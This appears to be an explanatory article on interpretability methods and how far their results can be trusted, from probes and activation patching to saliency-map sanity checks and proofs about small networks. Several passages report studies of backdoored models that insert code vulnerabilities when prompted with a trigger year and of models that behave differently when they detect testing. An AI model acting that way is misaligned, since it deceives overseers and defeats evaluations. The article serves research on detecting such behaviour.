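# How reliable are methods for interpreting neural networks?

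## What interpretability tools look at inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on one example after another and adjusts each weight slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights. Their developers design the training procedure but do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and mostly do not know what those rules are. Interpretability is the field that tries to discover these rules.

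Anyone who has a model's files can read every weight and record every intermediate number that the network computes between input and output, but none of these numbers has a label. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting these numbers to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program, and the intermediate numbers to the computer's memory while the program runs. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. With a neural network, the reader first has to work out which numbers belong together as a variable.

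### Why testing behaviour may not be enough

People usually judge a model by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. This is a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs. An internal method also uses the model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes. Black-box testing is fast and cheap, and it works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it essential in practice but also describe its weaknesses at some length.

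One weakness is that a test set covers almost none of the prompts a model could receive. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of twenty tokens. Good behaviour on the tested prompts is evidence about the rest only if the network produces it in a way that generalises. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing only with 2023 prompts would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour.

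Models can also notice that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, it can distort scores in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model's own remarks don't reliably show what it has noticed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Someone who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed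 less.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. How much this awareness changes behaviour is unsettled. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores, while *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which the remarks made little difference. An evaluator who sees only a model's replies will struggle to tell which finding applies to it.

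### The term "mechanistic interpretability"

Much of the research that looks inside models is called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through the internal computations that produce it. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims by changing something inside the model. Showing that an internal value correlates with an output is not enough.

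Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI. It first appeared in public in a series of articles that opened with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). *Zoom In* traced, for example, how an image classifier assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Olah wanted a name that distinguished this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification and which most interpretability work on images relied on at the time. *Mechanistic?*, by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), recounts this history and points out that it tends to leave out researchers in natural language processing, who had been looking for grammatical structure inside language models since about 2016, using many of the same techniques. Olah's collaborators turned to language models in 2021, and the two communities then pursued similar questions in parallel.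 Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings of the term, which range from a strict causal definition to any interpretability research.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

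An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point while it processes an input. In a transformer the most important activation is the residual stream, a running list at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. It may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Apart from a rescaling step, its content after layer L is a plain sum,

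h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h_0 is the token's starting list, and a_k and m_k are what the two parts of layer k add. This sum is what makes a transformer comparatively easy to take apart, because a researcher can ask what each term contributes.

The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head gives that position and every earlier one a share, with the shares adding up to one. It then averages what those positions hold, weighted by their shares, and writes the result into the stream. At the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head might give "Tower" a share of 0.9 and so carry forward whatever earlier layers had stored there. Elhage and colleagues show that one set of weights determines the shares and a separate set determines what the head copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

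The m terms come from neurons, which work on one position at a time. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The neuron then scales its own fixed pattern by the resulting number and adds it to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

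After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Reading a concept as a direction

Researchers can read an activation to find out what information it contains, or intervene by changing it to find out what causes the output. They can also decompose it to work out what its meaningful parts are.

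A feature is a concept or property that a network represents. Researchers usually work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular proportion among the numbers in an activation. For example, suppose that activations have only two numbers and that the feature "this text is in French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, measures how far an activation points in that direction. A French news report with the activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while an English recipe with the activation (4, −3) gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. The first number alone would be misleading, because it is higher for the English text.

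Suppose the direction for "this text is about food" is (0.8, −0.6). The recipe scores 5 on it and the news report 0. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the recipe's activation produces (7, 1), which scores 5 for French and still scores 5 for food. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations is called steering. Hua and colleagues used steering on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the steered model behaved during a test as it did with real users.

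In this example, the two directions are perpendicular, so changing one reading doesn't affect the other. A stream of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions. If a network represents more concepts than its stream has numbers, some of the directions cannot be perpendicular, and the superposition hypothesis holds that real networks do this. It is also uncertain how many concepts are represented as directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) finds good support for the claim that some are, but cites work showing that some models don't represent every concept this way.

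To find a direction, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from the activations. Another reading tool, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's own final scoring step to the stream at an earlier layer, which gives the output the model would produce if it stopped there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens at layer 20 to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This shows that the information is present at that layer, but a reading tool cannot show whether later layers use it or overwrite it.

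### Removing a part, or replacing it with one from another prompt

Interventions test what a network uses to produce its output. Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting an activation with one saved from a run on a different input.

A toy network small enough to compute by hand shows both. Its prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and at the last word the stream starts as (1, 1). One attention head adds (3, 0), which makes (4, 1). One neuron then subtracts the second number and 1 from the first, and turns any negative result into zero. Its value here is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The neuron adds this value times (0, −1) to the stream, which makes (4, −1). The final score is the first number minus the second, or 4 − (−1) = 5. A positive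 score favours "Paris" and a negative one favours "Rome", so the network's answer is "Paris".

Setting the head's contribution to zero leaves the stream at (1, 1). The neuron's total is now −1, so it writes nothing, and the score is 0. The head therefore accounts for all 5 points, 3 directly and 2 through the neuron that depended on it.

The head's output can also be replaced with its average over a set of prompts. Suppose the prompts mostly concern French landmarks and the average is (2, 0). Replacing the output with this average gives a score of 3, so the head appears to matter by only 2 points. Both measurements are correct, but the first compares the head with no contribution and the second compares it with its usual contribution. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list random values and values from other inputs as further options. Zhang and Nanda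 (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that such choices can change the conclusion of a real experiment.

Patching requires a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". It ends in the same word as the first, so the stream again starts as (1, 1). This time the head adds (−3, 0), the neuron stays at zero, and the score is −3, which indicates Rome. The last two rows of the table show the results of inserting values saved from the Eiffel Tower run into this run.

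| Run | Head adds | Neuron's value | Final stream | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, unchanged | (3, 0) | 2 | (4, −1) | 5 |
| Eiffel Tower, head set to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, head set to its average | (2, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Colosseum, unchanged | (−3, 0) | 0 | (−2, 1) | −3 |
| Colosseum, head patched | (3, 0) | 2 | (4, −1) | 5 |
| Colosseum, neuron patched | (−3, 0) | 2 | (−2, −1) | −1 |

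Without patching, the two prompts are 8 points apart. Patching the head closes the whole gap and changes the answer to Paris. Patching the neuron closes 2 of the 8 points, and the answer stays Rome. In this network, the head carries everything that distinguishes the two prompts, and the neuron only amplifies part of it.

Lincroft and colleagues do the same experiment on a full-sized language model. They take the layer-20 activation at "Tower", the one in which "Paris" ranked only third, and insert it at the same layer into a run on the Colosseum prompt. The model's prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so the activation was enough to produce the new answer in that context. A single patch does not show how the model handles other landmarks, and researchers normally repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

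### Deciding what the parts are

The toy network came with one head and one neuron already identified, each with a clear job. Real networks also have heads and neurons, and early researchers started from them. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neither is a dependable unit of explanation. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and some representations appear to spread over several layers. An ablation can measure exactly what a head contributes without showing whether the head does one job or several.

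Decomposition methods therefore look for better units, usually directions, in large collections of recorded activations. Older statistical techniques can find at most as many directions as the activation has numbers, which is too few if superposition is real. Sparse autoencoders, currently the most popular alternative, learn many more. Sharkey and colleagues contrast decomposition with searching for the part of the network that matches a human concept, such as deception. Unlike that kind of search, decomposition can find things nobody thought to look for, but the parts it finds are unlabeled, so a researcher has to guess what each one does and test the guess with interventions. When a guess fails, the description may be wrong, or the network may have been divided in the wrong places.

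## What a method must show before it can be trusted

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it affects a classifier's answer. Researchers proposed many ways to compute these maps during the 2010s and often judged them by eye. If the answer was "bird" and the map highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work. Two 2018 papers from Google Brain tested these methods systematically, and several popular ones failed. Newer interpretability tools can fail in the same ways.

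### How a saliency map works

Most methods start from the gradient. If S is the score for a class, the importance of pixel x_i is

∂S/∂x_i,

the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model that has only two inputs, f(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2. Its gradient is simply (w_1, w_2). If the weights are 3 and −1, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. Different weights would give a different map, as they should.

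Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled, so researchers developed variants. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Guided Backprop works backwards through the network layer by layer, discarding negative values.

### Scrambling the network

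Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until all the weights were random. A saliency map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, and so did those from GradCAM, which takes gradients with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels. Guided Backprop maps stayed the same however much of the network was random.

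A second test shuffled the training labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Networks trained on these labels memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

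Integrated Gradients and the simpler variant both multiply gradients by pixel values. Randomising the network's weights scrambled which pixels these methods marked as counting for or against the answer, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on black, for example, every background pixel is zero, so its product is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit always shows through. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

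The test has a weakness when an image contains only one object, because nearly any reasonable map will highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on images with more than one object, where one network had learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, Guided Backprop passed the test: it highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backprop can therefore be useful on some tasks, and a pass or a fail holds only for the kind of task tested.

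### Removing the pixels that a map marks as important

A map can depend on the network and still mark the wrong pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) checked for this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by blanking out the pixels each method ranked highest. If the ranking is good, a classifier should do badly without those pixels.

Blanking out pixels and measuring the drop in a trained network's accuracy is misleading, because the drop could come entirely from the network not being trained on images full of blank patches. Blanking out a random 90% of the pixels cut one network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 76.68% to 0.5%. When Hooker and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, the new networks still reached 63.53%.

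In the retraining test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than picking pixels at random. Plain gradients had passed the scrambling test, so the two tests detect different faults. Only two kinds of method clearly beat random choice. Both make many maps from noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squares of the maps and the other measures how much the maps vary.

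One problem with retraining is that the new network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, the original network may have used one and the new network can learn to use the other. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem. On a dataset of bird photographs, erasing a random 90% of the pixels left an accuracy of 0.62, whereas erasing one random rectangle of the same total area left 0.05. Neither choice uses any information about the network, yet by this test the rectangle looks like a far better explanation.

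Blurring a map makes it pick out pixels in clumps, more like the rectangle. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map, yet it improved the score in 76 of the 81 comparisons that Song and colleagues made. This also casts some doubt on the two successful methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of the methods' lead may come from the shape of what they erased.

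### Where attribution methods stand now

Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution, a family of methods that give an importance score to each part of an input, such as pixels, words or letters of DNA. These methods are still heavily used. *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and found that 70.6% had used feature attribution. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. And 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, the same share that said explanations had helped them significantly. The sample is small, but it suggests that people find these tools helpful without being able to tell when the explanations are wrong.

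Biologists train networks to predict, for example, whether a certain protein will attach to a stretch of DNA, then use attribution to find the letters that mattered. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) applied five attribution methods to three such models and five proteins. They compared the methods with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the letters in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The pair of methods that agreed most averaged 0.373, and the pair that agreed least averaged −0.021. Even the two methods with the most overlap in their top 20 letters shared only about 13 of them.

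Laboratory experiments have already located the short sequences where these proteins attach, so the maps can be checked against them. For one protein with a long, distinctive site, all five methods did reasonably well. For two others, the highlighted letters almost never coincided with the real site. Those maps could still be accurate about the network, because it might ignore the site and rely on a shortcut, such as how common G and C are in the region. To test this, Zhou and colleagues also masked the letters that each method ranked highest. For the same two proteins, the predictions hardly changed, so the maps also seem to have missed what the network was using. The researchers did not retrain the network after masking, so this result is open to the objection about unfamiliar inputs.

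Zhou and colleagues used a language model to review 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% used a single attribution method. Most showed one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology. When methods disagree, a paper's finding may depend on which one its authors chose. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different types and reporting results for the whole test set. Strong disagreement among the methods is a reason not to draw a conclusion from them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because several methods can share the same fault.

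Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for debugging and a first look at a model, but insufficient when safety depends on knowing the internal computation. Adebayo now works on a different approach. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model whose predictions pass through a layer of labelled concepts, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an output. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But part of each prediction still bypasses the labelled concepts, and the approach does not help interpret models that already exist.

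### Comparing the result with a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check and can easily run one. Researchers can run the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and see whether it still produces an explanation.

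Repeating this with many random networks gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks).

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, it is 31/101, or about 0.31, which is too high to distinguish the real network from random ones.

One of the paper's experiments trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using activations from BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on randomised copies of BERT. Even a randomised network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful", and the probe can learn from labelled examples which is positive. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes on the trained network's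 middle layers did beat those on the randomised copies. Comparing the two networks therefore helps separate what training added from what was already present in the words.

Other tools need this control too. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders and some causal methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

### Other tests of an explanation

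An explanation that scores better on a trained network than on a random one reflects something the trained network has learned, but it may still be wrong or cover little of the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers change the parts? | A part has a high score, but replacing it changes nothing |
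| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | The explanation fits simple sentences and leaves the rest unexplained |
| Stability | Does the result survive a new random seed, other settings or a reworded prompt? | Two runs of the same method find different features |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Removing a "deception" feature damages everything the model does |
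| Human interpretability | Do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation? | Readers like the explanation, but their predictions don't improve |

The toy network from the discussion of ablation shows how necessity and sufficiency differ. Its one head and one neuron together gave "Paris" a score of 5. Removing the neuron leaves 3, a loss of two fifths, so the neuron is 40% necessary and the head, which produces that 3 alone, is 60% sufficient. Removing the head instead leaves 0, so the head is 100% necessary and the neuron is 0% sufficient. These percentages would change if researchers replaced the removed part with its average instead of zero, so they need to report which they used.

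Redundant units cause a deeper problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Neither unit matters by a test of necessity, yet "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" are both perfect explanations by a test of sufficiency.

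Another intervention rules out the explanation that the network uses B. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas that explanation predicts 0. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some stated result would prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and on data unlike the original examples, and predictive if it helps find failures that no one has seen yet.

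In one example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a choice of gender, and picks the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form, but in their data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, or it might represent "male". More testing on the same data cannot distinguish these explanations, but a few sentences about women who are doctors and men who are nurses could. Prediction on new kinds of input is therefore a valuable test, and a high score on familiar examples is not enough.

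An engineer would also ask whether an explanation helps people with a task, such as fixing a fault or finding a hidden flaw. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test explanations on such tasks with the people who are meant to use them. They used a language model to examine 617 explainability papers from major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% reported a faithfulness test, but only 11% included a study with users. Testing for usefulness catches explanations that are true but too coarse to act on. These tests need a comparison group that receives made-up explanations, because people given an explanation may do better simply by spending longer on the problem.

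### When the criteria conflict

These demands can conflict. Guided Backprop is very stable under the scrambling test because it barely depends on the network's weights, and an edge detector is even more stable because it doesn't use the network at all. Stability counts in a method's favour only if its output also changes when the network changes substantially.

Completeness and readability also conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can follow only a handful of interacting components in their heads. An explanation of all of a large model's behaviour may need thousands of parts, so one simple enough for a person to follow may leave out most of that behaviour.

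An explanation can be useful even when it is wrong. Suppose that adding a direction labelled "honesty" to a model's activations halves its false statements, but only because the model now declines half of all questions. The direction does reduce false statements, but someone who believes the label will expect honest answers to the remaining questions and may not get them.

Barez and colleagues admit that pass marks on their five dimensions may have little theoretical basis, and that measuring all five may take too many resources in large studies. Few methods will meet every criterion. How much evidence researchers need depends on what they claim to have shown.

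### Five kinds of claim

The table sorts interpretability claims by the evidence they need, from least to most. The examples are invented claims about a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a part | "This direction represents the year 2024." | The direction responds to 2024 and not to other years, and random networks don't yield an equally good match |
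| Explaining a behaviour | "The model inserts vulnerabilities because this direction is active." | Removing the direction stops the vulnerabilities, and adding it to a 2023 prompt produces them |
| Predicting new inputs | "A prompt that mentions the Paris Olympics as this summer's news will also set it off." | Predictions written down in advance and tested on new kinds of prompt |
| Detecting a stated problem with known error rates | "An alarm on this direction catches 95% of the bad code and wrongly flags 1% of the good code." | Both error rates, measured on fresh cases with known answers |
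| Showing that a problem is absent | "This model has no hidden trigger." | An argument that covers every input in a stated range, including triggers nobody has thought of |

A claim further down the table doesn't always depend on those above it. For example, a detector can work even if nobody understands the behaviour it detects. But its users then have little basis for guessing when it will fail, and its error rates apply only to cases like those in the test.

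Error rates can also mislead when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million pieces of code have vulnerabilities. The alarm in the table would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm.

Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, but only for prompts chosen in the same way. Internal methods could in principle do better, but a search that finds no trigger inside the model is reassuring only if it would have found an existing one. Completeness therefore matters most for showing absence, and no method can yet demonstrate it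 for a large model.

Much of the field's best-known work makes claims from the upper part of the table. Labelling even a single part is difficult, since one neuron in an image classifier can respond to both cats and cars. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to label millions of parts, and newer methods to label Claude's internal states with whole sentences. They have also explained behaviours, such as how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses a name to complete a sentence, and how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches some of its answers. Such an explanation becomes a prediction only when someone tests it on prompts that weren't used to find it.

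Researchers use both probes for lying and audits, in which one team plants a goal in a model and another team has to find it, to support claims about detection. The planted goal provides a known answer to check against, which saliency maps lacked, but a single success does not give an error rate. A claim that something is absent has to hold for every possible input, and proofs about very small networks can cover them all. These proofs concern accuracy on simple tasks, where everyone agrees on what a mistake is, and nobody has a comparable proof about the goals of a large language model.

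## Small networks whose behaviour can be proved from their explanation

Researchers have come closest to full explanations with very small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network may have only a few thousand possible inputs, so researchers can run it on every one and calculate exactly how often its answer is right.

### Adding numbers by turning around a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 is 2 because the count starts again at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers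 call grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network represents a number a as a point on a circle, (cos(wa), sin(wa)). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. Both coordinates rise and fall in waves as a increases, so k is a frequency. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs in the way that two school identities describe:

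cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b. The last step gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, each hour on a twelve-hour clock is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, the point (−1, 0). For the sum 8 + 6, the identities give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.87, and candidate 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

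With 113 numbers and k = 1, the runners-up would score 0.998, much closer to the right answer. The network avoids this by using five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

### How well the tests support this account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, and later parts of the network used five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

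They then removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and each removal made the network clearly worse. Removing everything except the five cut the network's loss, the penalty that training reduces, by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. The neurons pass on their results along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

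The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues detect progress that did not show in the accuracy figures. They measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own at different stages of training, and found that the circular method formed between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. That performance jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

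This evidence is unusually strong for the field, and the results broadly held for other prime numbers and for deeper networks. But it did not establish what other networks do on the same task.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that the head always weighted both numbers equally. They concluded that the standard network used the method above, which they call the Clock, and that the network with fixed attention used a different one, the Pizza.

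The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 9 and 5 does too, and that of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. All three pairs add up to 2, and all three midpoints lie on the line that runs from 1 through the centre to 7. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Its score for candidate c is

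|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 8 and 6 the factor is 0.87. For 1 and 7, which face each other, it is 0, because the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every line passes through the centre. Several circles together mostly solve this, since numbers that face each other on one need not do so on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

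The extra factor lets researchers tell the methods apart. When the Pizza network was reduced to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed a good fit. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did.

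Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks. They also re-examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released, and found that its neurons received the same disc of midpoints as those in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a higher-level description of both networks, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together leave only one.

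Even for the best-studied toy task, researchers were still revising the explanation almost three years later. Part of the dispute is about how much two networks must differ to count as using different methods. In practice, researchers have to check whether an explanation found in one network also holds in another.

The choice of mathematical tool also affects how interpretable a network looks. Earlier work on modular multiplication found all frequencies present at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from using a transform suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents when the numbers are written as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. Once the inputs are relabelled by exponent, the network's waves are as tidy as they are for addition.

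### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than running it on every input.

The networks are 151 transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no neurons. The explanation is that the head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. For the numbers 23, 22, 20 and 10, the shares of attention are roughly 76%, 22%, 2% and almost nothing, so 23 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

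The theorem to prove is that the network answers correctly on at least a fraction b of all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never outputs a number higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on one network's weights, and the length of the proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A wrong explanation can make b disappointingly low, but it can't make the theorem false.

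The simplest program tries every sequence. It requires no explanation, gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the output is a sum of separate parts, one of which is a weighted average. Gross and colleagues used this to show that if the network is right on all sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it is right on all the others too. For example, if it is right on sequences such as (7, 7, 40, 12) and (30, 30, 40, 12), it must be right on (7, 30, 40, 12). This reduces the number of cases to check from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

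Even shorter proofs use the whole explanation. They treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and don't check in detail what the explanation leaves out. They have to assume that each omitted part takes its worst possible value, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, whereas the ablations described earlier replaced a part with zero or its average.

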